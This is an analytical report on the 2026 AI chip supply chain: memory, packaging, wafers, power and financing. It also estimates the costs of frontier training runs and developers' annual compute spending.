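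The supply of memory for AI could grow much faster than total memory production because memory was in effect diverted from phones and PCs, but that source of growth is finite. If AI's share of DRAM rose from half to 60 percent in a year when total supply grew by 16 percent, the memory available to AI would grow by about 39 percent (0.60 × 1.16 / 0.50 = 1.39). World output of H100e has recently grown by about 150 percent a year, and newer chips do not need less memory for the same computing power. A B300 carries 288 gigabytes, or about 114 per H100e, compared with 80 on the original H100.

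### Advanced packaging

In CoWoS, short for "chip on wafer on substrate", the packaging plant places processor dies and HBM stacks side by side on a thin base layer with wiring far denser than a circuit board can carry. The plant then mounts this layer on a larger substrate that connects it to the rest of the computer. The dense wiring lets the processor read data from all the memory stacks at once.

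TSMC does most of the packaging for leading AI chips. Intel offers a competing method called EMIB-T, and specialist packagers such as ASE can take on some steps. In July 2026 Wei said TSMC's packaging capacity was so tight that "it limits my customers' growth", and he welcomed Intel's alternative. When rivals package more chips, TSMC can sell more processor wafers, which bring in most of its revenue.

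Trade estimates put CoWoS capacity at about 130,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) cites market chatter that capacity will reach at least 200,000 in 2027. TSMC has confirmed neither number.

Even if both are right, the number of packages would grow by less than the roughly 54 percent increase in wafers, because packages are getting larger. Engineers measure them in reticles. One reticle is the largest area a lithography machine can expose at once, about 858 square millimetres. Blackwell's base layer covers about 3.3 reticles. In October TSMC said it was already producing 5-reticle packages in volume and developing 9- and 14-reticle versions. If the typical package grew from 3.3 to 5 reticles, 200,000 wafers would yield about as many packages as 130,000 do now, though each package would hold more processors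 and memory.

### Testing and assembly into servers

A packaged chip must pass tests before it goes into a server, and some newer products need more testing than their predecessors. Wei said in July that testing machines had become scarce and that TSMC was spending more on them.

Server makers, including Taiwanese companies such as Hon Hai (Foxconn) and Wistron, then combine the chips with ordinary processors, network parts, power supplies and cooling. Assembly doesn't require wafer factories, so it is easier to expand than the earlier steps, and delays are more likely to come from missing parts than from a shortage of assembly lines.

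Some of the parts in short supply are cheap, such as power-management chips, which control the electricity supply inside a server and are made with decades-old processes of around 90 to 180 nanometres. TSMC reports a shortage of them because AI data centres need so many. The supply of ordinary processors, which cost more, is also a problem because AI agents use them heavily and they need the same advanced wafers as AI chips. TSMC is therefore working with customers to balance the output of the two. Making more AI chips and fewer ordinary processors could leave some of the new AI chips without a server.

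### How the tightest step has changed since 2023

In 2023, packaging limited output more than any other manufacturing step. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said that September that the shortage was in CoWoS packaging capacity, not chips, and that the company could meet about 80 percent of its customers' needs. In response, TSMC roughly doubled CoWoS capacity in 2024 and planned to double it again in 2025.

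As packaging capacity expanded, it required more memory and processors. Epoch AI judges that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) was perhaps the most binding constraint by late 2025. That December, a Micron executive called the gap between demand and supply the most significant in 25 years in the industry. At about the same time, TSMC warned that advanced wafers were three times short of demand.

Packaging is still a bottleneck, however, alongside memory and advanced wafers. Wei said in June 2026 that supply restrictions were "everywhere", and in July he described packaging as a limit on customers' growth. Chen reported in September that 3-nanometre and 2-nanometre wafers and CoWoS packaging were all still in short supply.

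It is hard to judge from prices which of the three is scarcest. Memory prices have more than quadrupled, and in July Wei cited a memory company's gross margin of 86 percent, compared with 67.7 percent at TSMC. But TSMC deliberately avoids sharp price increases, so a small rise there doesn't show that its shortage is small. Wei said that customers could not survive a four- or fivefold rise in wafer prices, and Sohail expects TSMC to raise its 3-nanometre prices by only 15 percent. The packaging shortage is the most likely to ease first, since Chen reports that packaging equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive, while IDC expects memory to remain scarce until late 2028.

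### From wafers to dollars

The B300 shows how few wafers lie behind Nvidia's revenue. The following example assumes that each of its two processor dies measures 800 square millimetres, close to the limit of one reticle. A standard approximation gives the number of whole dies that fit on a round wafer:

dies per wafer ≈ πd²/4A − πd/√(2A)

Here d is the wafer's diameter and A is the area of a die. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies at the edge. With d = 300 and A = 800, the result is 88 − 24, or about 64 dies.

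If 80 percent of the dies are usable, one wafer provides about 51, enough for 25 chips. A yield this high is plausible for such large dies only because designers include spare cores and switch off faulty ones. If packaging ruins 5 percent of the chips, 24 remain, and at $43,000 each they sell for about $1.03 million. Assuming TSMC charges $18,000 for the wafer, the processor silicon in each chip costs $750, less than 2 percent of the chip's price. Even at a yield of 60 percent, the chips from one wafer would sell for almost $800,000.

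If Nvidia sold only B300s, its estimated chip sales of $320 billion in 2026 would amount to about 7.4 million of them. The table extends the calculation to packaging and memory. It assumes that 16 packages fit on a CoWoS wafer, about 520 memory dies fit on a DRAM wafer, and 65 percent of those dies end up in working stacks. Each B300 uses 96 memory dies, in eight stacks of twelve.

| Type of wafer | Finished B300s per wafer | Wafers a month for $320 billion of sales |
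|---|---|---|
| Processor | 24 | 26,000 |
| Packaging (CoWoS) | 15 | 41,000 |
| Memory (DRAM for HBM) | 3.4 | 180,000 |

All of these figures are rough, and the memory row is the least certain because manufacturers disclose little about HBM yields. But the large differences between the rows would remain even if the estimates were well off. The processors need 26,000 wafers a month, equal to about 15 percent of TSMC's reported 3-nanometre capacity, although Blackwell is made on the older 5-nanometre lines. Packaging needs more wafers than the processors because the base layer must also hold the memory. It takes up about a third of the CoWoS capacity estimated for the end of 2026. HBM needs about seven times as many wafers as the processors, which helps explain why the boom in AI chips has raised the price of phones.

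When processor wafers are the scarcest input, 1,000 more wafers would add $1 billion to Nvidia's revenue and about 61,000 H100 equivalents to the world's supply of computing power. The factories that make Nvidia's processors produce about that many wafers for it in a day.

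## How fast output can grow, and what else could set the limit

If the computing power of the AI chips sold each year kept growing 2.5-fold a year, as it has since 2024, the world would produce 75–90 million H100e in 2027 and more than a billion in 2030. Whether that rate can continue depends on how much more buyers spend, how many more chips the factories can make, and how much faster each new chip is.

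### More money, more chips and faster chips

There are two ways to split the growth:

new compute = dollars spent × compute per dollar

new compute = number of chips × compute per chip

The money comes mostly from capital expenditure (capex), or spending on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* finds that capex at Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle has grown 70 percent a year since early 2023, to nearly half a trillion dollars in 2025. Chips have historically become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year, according to Epoch AI. Multiplying these annual growth factors (1.7 × 1.3) gives about 2.2, somewhat less than the measured 2.5.

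The 30 percent figure is for chips on the market, regardless of how many were sold. Weighted by sales, performance per dollar rose 45 percent a year between 2023 and 2025, before adjusting for inflation, according to Epoch AI. Nearly all of the gain came after mid-2024, when buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. In Epoch's data, the B300 delivers about a third more performance per dollar than the B200. Its 8-bit speed is the same, so the data evidently include its faster 4-bit arithmetic. Recalculating with 8-bit speeds, which the H100e measure uses, lowers the yearly gain to about 37 percent.

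| Basis | Growth in spending | Growth in compute per dollar | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run trend in chips | 1.7 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Chips bought since 2023, as published | 1.7 | 1.45 | 2.5 |
| Chips bought since 2023, at 8-bit speeds | 1.7 | 1.37 | 2.3 |
| Chips bought in 2025 alone, at 8-bit speeds | 1.63 | 1.68 | 2.7 |
| 2026 (estimate) | 2.0 | 1.05–1.25 | 2.1–2.5 |

The last two rows use spending on chips instead of hyperscaler capex. The result for 2025 matches Epoch AI's own estimate that newly installed compute grew 2.7 times that year. In 2025, better chips contributed about as much to growth as higher spending did. In 2026, most of the growth came from higher spending, because the B300 did not improve 8-bit speed per dollar and Rubin had barely begun to ship.

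The small remaining gap in the first three rows is probably because hyperscaler capex only approximates spending on chips. It includes buildings and ordinary servers, and it leaves out other chip buyers. Some of the spending also comes before the chips do. Dylan Patel told the Dwarkesh Podcast that only part of this year's capex pays for compute that goes online this year, while much of the rest prepares for later years.

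Chip production has to supply only the growth in compute that doesn't come from faster chips. The speed of a leading AI chip has grown about 1.6 times a year since 2015, according to Epoch AI, so 2.5-fold annual growth in compute requires about 55 percent more chips each year (2.5 / 1.6). Wafer use grows faster than the number of chips when designers put more silicon into each chip, as Nvidia did with Blackwell's two dies.

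The installed stock has grown faster than yearly production. It roughly tripled in 2025, when the world added about 14 million H100e to the 6 million or so sold earlier. Adding 30–35 million in 2026 would multiply the stock of 20 million by only 2.5 to 2.75. In May, Epoch AI expected the stock to grow about threefold again, but its *Data Insights* put one-year growth at 2.6 times in November.

### Why factories respond slowly to high prices

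A chip factory, or fab, takes two to four years to build and sometimes longer, according to the Center for a New American Security's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026). Much of that time goes into building the clean room, where a single speck of dust can ruin a chip. The fab then needs machines from toolmakers, which have their own backlogs.

Until recently, AI chip production could grow without many new fabs, because AI used so little of the existing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest AI chip designers used more than 90 percent of the world's CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory but only about 12 percent of its advanced processor wafers. TSMC's 3-nanometre lines ran at about 70 percent of capacity in early 2025 and at or above 100 percent by the end of the year, partly because TSMC delayed maintenance.

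AI chips can keep taking wafers from other products for a few more years. TSMC's total capacity has grown by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage each year, according to a Korean report on the company's October investor call (박, 2026, *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*). If AI's use of wafers grew 60 percent a year while capacity grew 8 percent, its share of capacity would rise from 12 percent in 2025 to 39 percent in 2028. The actual share may rise more slowly because TSMC is concentrating its expansion on advanced processes. But phone and laptop makers already have contracts for many of those wafers, and AI chip designers all want the same few processes.

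Chipmakers are also afraid of building too much. During the COVID-19 pandemic, carmakers cancelled chip orders and then could not get their places back, which cost them an estimated $210 billion in 2021. Customers began ordering twice what they needed, and chipmakers that expanded to meet these inflated orders were left with idle plants. Memory makers have been through this so often that the number of significant producers has fallen from more than 20 in the 1990s to three. CNAS reports that capital spending at TSMC and the large memory companies was lower in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, even though the AI boom had begun. The shortage of factories in 2026 is largely due to chipmakers not starting more of them in those years.

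A foundry gains much less from extra capacity than its customers do. In the earlier B300 example, TSMC charges $18,000 for a processor wafer, and Nvidia sells the resulting chips for about $1.03 million. At their current gross margins, TSMC loses about $12,000 in gross profit on each wafer it lacks the capacity to make, and Nvidia loses about $770,000. But if TSMC builds too much, it pays for the idle fab. TSMC's Wei admitted he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real. Customers could take over some of this risk by paying in advance or guaranteeing their orders.

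High margins are nevertheless drawing in investment. TSMC keeps about 66 percent of its revenue after production costs, and 张 reports that the company has nearly 25 construction projects under way. It plans to spend $60–64 billion in 2026, and analysts expect $75–90 billion in 2027. Elon Musk also plans a chip factory called Terafab, which may become a new competitor. TSMC is discussing whether it could use some of Terafab's capacity, provided that TSMC runs the plant.

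This investment will take years to relieve the shortage. TSMC raised its forecast for 2026 sales growth to 44 percent in October but left its capex budget unchanged, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). Even the highest forecast for 2027 implies that TSMC's capex will grow about 45 percent, well below the 70 percent trend among hyperscalers. In April Wei said that supply would not meet demand until 2027, but by October TSMC expected supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026. The chief executive of SK Hynix has said the memory shortage could last until 2030. By then the new plants could start production together and create another glut.

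### Two forecasts and their record

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, April 2025) predicted chip supply year by year for *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. The forecast can now be compared with two years of estimates.

| H100e | Forecast | Estimated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Production in 2025 | 11 million | nearly 14 million |
| Total by end of 2025 | 18 million | about 20 million sold |
| Production in 2026 | 25 million | 30–35 million |
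| Total by end of 2026 | 40 million | 50–55 million sold |
| Total by end of 2027 | 100 million | |

Supply has exceeded Dean's forecast in both years. Sales are the better comparison because Dean's totals follow production closely. Measured against chips in operation, the forecast for the end of 2025 was slightly too high, since only 12–16 million H100e were running by then. The total for 2025 was nearly right partly because two errors offset each other. Dean started with 8.5 million H100e at the end of 2024, more than Epoch AI's data imply, and then expected slower growth than occurred. The forecast of 100 million by the end of 2027 now looks cautious, since production would need to grow only 1.3 to 1.7 times that year to reach it.

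Dean expected chip efficiency to improve by a factor of 1.35 a year and chip production, measured by area, to grow by a factor of 1.65. For production, Dean assumed that packaging and memory capacity would double each year but that harder manufacturing would cancel part of the gain. Dean also thought processor wafers were "very unlikely" to limit production for three years, because AI had used at most 3 percent of the relevant TSMC lines in 2023. By 2026, these wafers were among the inputs in shortest supply. Dean was right about AI's small share but overlooked how quickly other products would fill the same lines.

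Spending has exceeded Dean's forecast by more than production has. Dean projected $600 billion of spending on AI data centres in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027, but Epoch AI expects the yearly rate to approach $1 trillion during 2026. Some of the extra money is for chips that have not yet arrived, and some covers higher prices for memory and other parts.

In 2024, Epoch AI studied how large a training run the world could support by 2030. Training compute had been growing about fourfold a year, and if that continued, the largest run would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030. That run would need almost 20 million H100e. If one developer could get a fifth of the world's supply, the total supply would have to be about 100 million H100e.

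The study assumed that production of AI processors would grow 30 to 100 percent a year, in line with plans for packaging and memory. It also assumed that a single developer would have 10 to 40 percent of the world's chips, with about 80 percent of those free for training. The median estimate was 100 million H100e for one run, with a range of 20 million to 400 million. The median would be enough for a run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which would take a little over four months at 40 percent of peak speed.

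The study's upper growth rate has been more accurate so far. TSMC planned to reach 33,000–35,000 CoWoS wafers a month by the end of 2024, and the trade estimate of 130,000 for the end of 2026 implies that capacity nearly doubles each year between those dates. Even if growth in world production slowed to 50 percent a year after 2026, cumulative sales would reach about 440 million H100e by the end of 2030. One developer would then need about 28 percent of them to have 100 million for training. That share is within the study's range, but it would leave much less for everyone else.

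The study was less successful at ranking the limits. It expected electricity to become a constraint first and chips second, and it did not expect a wafer shortage. According to CNAS, electricity was the most common constraint in 2024 and 2025, but chips overtook it in 2026.

### Electricity

Chips' performance per watt has risen about as fast as their performance per dollar, so each dollar spent on chips needs roughly as much power as before, and demand for power grows about as fast as spending. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the hardware cost of the leading AI supercomputer had grown by a factor of 1.9 a year and its power needs by a factor of 2.0. The largest in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, cost about $7 billion and needed about 300 megawatts.

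The chips made in 2026 will need roughly 20–40 gigawatts once installed, including cooling and other equipment. The low end uses Dean's assumption of 700 watts per H100e, and the high end uses the 1,100 watts implied by OpenAI's data centres at the end of 2025. By comparison, all data centres in the United States drew an average of about 20 gigawatts in 2024, most of it for purposes other than AI.

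Electricity is cheap compared with the chips that use it. The 2024 study put the cost of a gas power plant without carbon capture at about $900 per kilowatt, while H100s cost about $17,000 per kilowatt of power they needed. It estimated that a developer who paid for all the necessary power plants would spend about 20 percent more than on hardware alone, rising to 40 percent by 2030. A company that can afford the chips can usually afford the power but may have to wait for it.

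The table's waiting times for power equipment come from the study, those for chip factories from CNAS, those for data centres from Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and those for packaging machines from the trade press.

| Item | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Packaging equipment | seven to nine months or more |
| Large AI data centre | under two years |
| Gas or solar power plant | under two years |
| Electrical transformer | up to two years |
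| Chip factory | two to four years, sometimes longer |
| Connection of a new power plant to the US grid | about five years |
| Transmission line | about ten years |

A data centre that can generate power on site avoids the two longest waits and can be ready before a new chip factory, unlike one that depends on new transmission lines. This may be why power has grown faster than the 2024 study assumed. Its central projection, based on utilities' plans, was 30 gigawatts of AI capacity in the United States by 2030. Worldwide capacity had already reached tens of gigawatts by late 2025. The record for power capacity at a single AI site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

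The limits on power and chips also affect each other. A company that expects to lack power orders fewer chips, as CNAS points out, so chipmakers see less demand and build less. If power then arrives sooner than expected, chips run short. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the bottleneck "goes back and forth" and had returned to chips.

### Money

Yearly AI capex of $1 trillion would be almost 1 percent of world output. The research firm Dell'Oro, which counts all data centres, not only those for AI, reports $726 billion of capex in 2025 and expects more than $1 trillion in 2026. A year earlier, it had expected capex to reach that level only in 2029, according to Network World's *Hyperscaler backlogs show growing demand for AI infrastructure* (2026).

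AI capex cannot keep growing 70 percent a year for long from such a large base. At that rate, it would rise from 1 percent of the world economy in 2026 to nearly 7 percent in 2030, assuming the world economy grew 5 percent a year in dollars. Epoch AI argues that spending could keep accelerating only if AI greatly sped up economic growth.

The hyperscalers' finances may slow them before then. Epoch AI finds that their cash spending on capex has grown about 70 percent a year, while their operating cash flow has grown only 23 percent. On those trends, capex overtook operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. The companies can still borrow or raise money from investors, and Epoch AI concluded in August, from a study of Anthropic's expansion, that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. But lenders can change their minds faster than manufacturers can change their production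 plans. Asian chip stocks fell sharply in October on worries about interest rates, returns on AI investment and calls to slow AI development.

Limited funding would slow growth but not stop it. If capex grew only as fast as operating cash flow, by a factor of 1.23 a year, and chips continued to improve by 30 percent a year, production would grow by a factor of about 1.6 a year. World output would reach about 210 million H100e in 2030, compared with more than a billion at the recent growth rate. If capex stayed flat, output would be about 90 million.

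### How to tell which limit binds

Rising rental prices for chips are the most often cited sign of a chip shortage, but a power shortage would raise them too, because the price of a GPU-hour covers a building and electricity as well as the chip. Other evidence is needed to separate these causes. The price of a GPU-hour rose about 30 percent in the first months of 2026. Renting an H100, a chip from 2022, cost more in May than it had several years earlier, although old chips normally become cheaper as better ones appear.

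| Observation | If chips bind | If power binds | If money binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rental price of a GPU-hour | High or rising | High or rising | Flat or falling |
| Delivered chips waiting for power | Few | Many | Few |
| Powered data-centre space waiting for chips | Common | Rare | Common |
| Advanced chip production lines | Full | Full until buyers cut orders | Partly idle |

Most of the evidence for 2026 fits the first column. TSMC's production lines are full, and it reportedly refused requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more capacity. Meta is keeping some older data centres in service for longer because it cannot get enough new servers. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, took about three months to install new hardware in May 2025 but only weeks by the end of that year, so its chips did not sit idle for long.

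TSMC has also looked for signs of the other two limits, because either would hurt its business. It tracks data-centre construction, checks its customers' finances and power supply, and has sent a team to inspect sites in the United States. In October it told investors that, even allowing for these constraints, demand exceeded what it could make. TSMC has an interest in sounding confident, but it would also bear the cost of any factory it turned out not to need.

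Evidence is lacking on how many chips sit idle, since Epoch AI tracks deliveries and no one publishes a worldwide total of chips in operation. The main limit for one company can also differ from the limit worldwide. In late 2025 Microsoft still named energy as its main concern, and a few months later OpenAI named chips. A growing delay between delivery and operation would be the clearest sign that power had become the tighter limit again.

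## What a next-generation frontier system costs

On typical assumptions, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million. A leading developer's yearly compute bill is several hundred times larger. OpenAI, for example, planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, and the hardware providing that compute would cost about $150 billion to buy.

### The final training run

The final-run cost is the number of chip-hours a run needs, multiplied by the price of a chip-hour:

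cost = training FLOP / (chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The part in brackets is the work one chip does in an hour. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chip reaches in practice, and 40 percent is a common assumption because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP therefore needs

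10²⁶ / (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3,600) ≈ 69 million chip-hours

At $2 an hour, that costs $139 million. About 32,000 H100s could finish the run in three months.

The cost would rise to $185 million if utilisation fell to 30 percent, or fall to about $69 million if the whole run used 8-bit numbers. The price of $2 per H100e-hour is close to what OpenAI seems to have paid in 2025. Epoch AI cites media reports that the company spent $16 billion on cloud computing that year, while its capacity grew from about 400,000 to 1.7 million H100e. If capacity averaged 1 million H100e, OpenAI paid about $1.80 per H100e-hour. Compute at short notice can cost far more. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of xAI's second site. If the full $15 billion were for Colossus 1, the price would be $5.70 per H100e-hour.

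Training compute is harder to estimate because developers usually keep it secret. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Some of these models had advanced the frontier, and some took much less than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). It also quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude. On the assumptions above, most of Anthropic's 2026 models each cost less than $140 million in chip time.

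The disclosure does not rule out more expensive runs. "Most" may not include Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable. McCandlish also believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, so theirs may need more compute. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion thread on the forum LessWrong, states that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks. But a developer can also use distillation, which trains a smaller model partly on the output of a larger one. The cost of the smaller model's run then understates what it took to develop the model, because it leaves out the larger model's training.

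Estimates for the next generation differ widely. In the same thread, the commenter Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next larger model will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Before the disclosure, Nesov had expected a 2027 frontier model to take 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI finds that the compute of frontier training runs grew four- to fivefold a year, though it has little data on closed models after early 2025. Two more years of such growth after Grok 4 would lead to even larger runs, of about 10²⁸ FLOP in 2027.

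| Training run | FLOP | Cost in 16-bit arithmetic | Cost in 8-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper limit for most 2026 Claude models | 10²⁶ | $140 million | $70 million |
| Grok 4 (estimate) | 5 × 10²⁶ | $690 million | $350 million |
| Next generation, Nesov's guess | 1.5 × 10²⁷ | $2.1 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Next generation, historical trend | 10²⁸ | $14 billion | $7 billion |

The costs in all four rows are based on H100s at $2 an hour and 40 percent utilisation. Newer chips would lower them. The trend row looks doubtful, at least for Anthropic, which disclosed that most of its models were still below 10²⁶ a year after Grok 4.

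### The forecast of billion-dollar runs

The most detailed history of these costs is *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, which covers 41 models released before 2024. Each was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. The study's preferred method starts from the price of the chips, servers and network, and charges the run only for the value that this hardware loses while the run lasts. Hardware loses value mainly because newer chips do more per dollar. The study assumes that a chip bought for $100 is worth about $72 a year later. The approximate formula is

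hardware cost of the run ≈ value of one chip at the start × chip-hours / 8,760 × 0.32

Here 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and 0.32 is the yearly rate at which the hardware loses value. An H100 costs about $42,000 with its share of the server and network, so a run of 69 million chip-hours on new H100s uses up about $108 million of hardware. Electricity adds about $6 million. The total of about $114 million is less than the $139 million in rent, which also covers the building and the cloud company's profit. For the models in the study, costs based on public rental prices were about twice as high on average as those from the preferred method.

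By that method, GPT-4 cost $40 million and was the most expensive run publicly announced at the time. Costs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Continuing that trend from GPT-4's release in March 2023 gives about $1 billion at the start of 2027.

The forecast now looks slightly early. In Dror Poleg's chart of Epoch AI's data, from *The price of the frontier*, the most expensive run with a published estimate costs about ten times as much as GPT-4's, or hundreds of millions of dollars. The chart's latest observation is from July 2026. Growth of 2.4 times a year would have multiplied the cost by about 18 by then, while a tenfold increase implies growth of 2.0 times a year, at the bottom of the study's range. But the chart includes only models whose compute someone has estimated, so it could easily miss a more expensive run. A next-generation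 model of the size Nesov expects would cost about a billion dollars or more at 2026 rental prices.

Some people in the industry expected such costs sooner. The study quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that developers would probably spend close to a billion dollars on a single run in 2024. Two years later, most of Anthropic's models cost a small fraction of that.

### What developers spend in a year

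Anthropic's securities filing of October 2026 is the best public record of a frontier developer's compute costs. Compute and infrastructure cost the company $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, a little over half of its operating expenses, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). These costs were $5.6 billion in the second quarter alone (Emily Forlini, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, 2026) and nearly $10 billion in the third (Josh You, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI, 2026).

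| Period | Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense |
|---|---|
| All of 2023 | $0.43 billion |
| First half of 2025 | $2.3 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | about $3.3 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $5.6 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | nearly $10 billion |

If the fourth quarter costs as much as the third, the total for 2026 will be about $29 billion. If spending rises as steeply again, the total will be about $36 billion. These totals cover incurred expenses and exclude the much larger sums that Anthropic has committed to spend in later years.

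OpenAI's planned spending of $50 billion is triple what it spent in 2025. Whizy Kim's *The great compute crunch* (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that in April OpenAI and Anthropic together expected to spend nearly $65 billion in 2026. If $50 billion of that was OpenAI's, Anthropic expected to spend about $15 billion, and it had spent more than that by the end of September.

OpenAI's data-centre capacity can be used to check its spending plan. Epoch AI reports that the company had 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. It spent $16 billion in 2025 on an average of 1.25 gigawatts, or about $13 billion per gigawatt. Some outside forecasts put its capacity at 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, which would make the average for that year about 3.7 gigawatts. At the same cost per gigawatt, OpenAI would spend about $47 billion, which is close to the plan.

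Anthropic's compute spending has grown about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. If those rates held for one more year, Anthropic would spend $115–145 billion in 2027 and OpenAI would spend $150 billion. OpenAI's forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts of capacity in 2027 implies lower spending. If it ended the year with 12 gigawatts, it would spend about $110 billion at the 2025 cost per gigawatt. A leading developer will therefore likely spend between $100 billion and $150 billion on compute in 2027, unless funding or chip deliveries fall short.

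Google, Meta and xAI do not publish comparable figures for their frontier work. Google and Meta also use their chips for advertising and other products, and Google rents many of its chips to customers, so their total spending would overstate what their AI laboratories use.

### Why experiments cost more than the final run

Anthropic seems to have split its 2025 compute much as OpenAI did, with about half serving users. Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's 2025 expenses at $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for training and research compute, based on press reports of the company's projections.

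Final runs can account for only part of that $4.1 billion. If Anthropic trained five models in the year with 10²⁶ FLOP each, at $140 million per model, they would have cost $700 million, or about a sixth of the total. A sixth model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP would raise the share to about a quarter. Most of the rest presumably went to experiments, failed runs and unreleased models.

Experiments use so much compute because a developer tries many ideas for each one it adopts. If researchers test 200 changes to a model's design, training data or reinforcement learning, and each test uses 1 percent of the final run's compute, the tests together use twice as much compute as the run. The most promising changes then need larger tests, because an improvement in a small model can disappear in a big one. The developer also uses compute to generate training data and evaluate half-finished models. This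 work goes on all year, whereas a final run may last a few months.

The share of compute used for experiments has probably risen. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* estimated, mainly from models from 2020 to 2022, that developing a model took 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as its final training run. The invented example of five Claude models gives a factor of almost six. Research now also uses a lot of inference, because researchers have AI agents write code and run experiments. *Leading AI companies* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, was recently doubling about every month.

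A final run therefore takes up little of a big developer's capacity. In 8-bit arithmetic, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 35 million H100e-hours. A developer with 1 million H100e has 8.8 billion H100e-hours in a year, so the run uses 0.4 percent of them. A run of 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP would still use only about 6 percent.

Serving users brings in money directly. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $11.6 billion, about twice what it spent on all its compute. A company that only wanted to train a frontier model could in principle do without the half of its compute that serves users, but it would need someone else to pay for the rest.

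Staff pay adds to these costs. For four models, including GPT-4, the 2024 study estimated that research staff made up 29 to 49 percent of the total cost of development, counting company shares as pay. Paying staff does not use chips, so it does not affect how many developers the chip supply can support.

### From rent to purchase price

Renting chips for one training run is not a realistic way to become a frontier developer. In the *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* section of *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that nobody can rent one of the world's largest clusters for just three months. He estimated that GPT-4's cluster cost about $500 million, while *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* put the purchase price of the hardware at $800 million. Either figure is more than ten times the $40 million cost of GPT-4's training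 run.

Developers that rent do not report a purchase price, but their rent gives a way to estimate it. The rent has to repay the hardware, with interest, before the hardware wears out or becomes obsolete. The yearly payment on hardware that costs K, lasts L years and is financed at interest rate i is

payment = K × i / (1 − (1 + i)⁻ᴸ)

The cloud company also charges for electricity, staff, repairs and its margin. The following example is for one Nvidia B300 at the $43,000 chip price used earlier. It assumes that the rest of the server and the network cost $27,000, that capital costs 10 percent a year, and that someone rents the chip all year.

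| Item | Purchase price | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Chip, server and network, lasting 5 years | $70,000 | $18,500 |
| Building and power equipment, lasting 15 years | $20,000 | $2,600 |
| Electricity, 2 kilowatts at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour | | $1,400 |
| Staff and repairs | | $1,500 |
| Cloud company's margin, 20 percent of the rent | | $6,000 |
| Total | $90,000 | $30,000 |

The hardware and building cost three times the yearly rent. Renting the chip costs $3.42 an hour, or $1.35 per H100e-hour. This is less than the estimated $1.80 OpenAI paid in 2025, partly because OpenAI was also renting older chips that provide less compute per dollar.

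The factor of three depends mostly on how long the hardware lasts. The purchase price is 2.1 times the yearly rent if chips last three years and 3.3 times if they last six. A shortage also lowers the factor. If rents rise by 30 percent while hardware prices stay the same, the factor falls from 3 to 2.3, so multiplying the yearly rent by three overestimates the purchase price.

One real case supports a factor close to three. Broadcom's financing for a gigawatt of Anthropic's capacity was $35 billion, 2.7 times the $13 billion a year that OpenAI paid per gigawatt in 2025. The comparison is approximate because the first figure is for TPUs and the second is mostly for Nvidia chips.

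If the hardware is worth three times annual spending, OpenAI's $50 billion bill for 2026 corresponds to about $150 billion of hardware. Anthropic's third-quarter spending, at an annual rate of close to $40 billion, corresponds to about $120 billion. Chip lifetimes of three to six years give ranges of roughly $105–165 billion for OpenAI and $85–130 billion for Anthropic.

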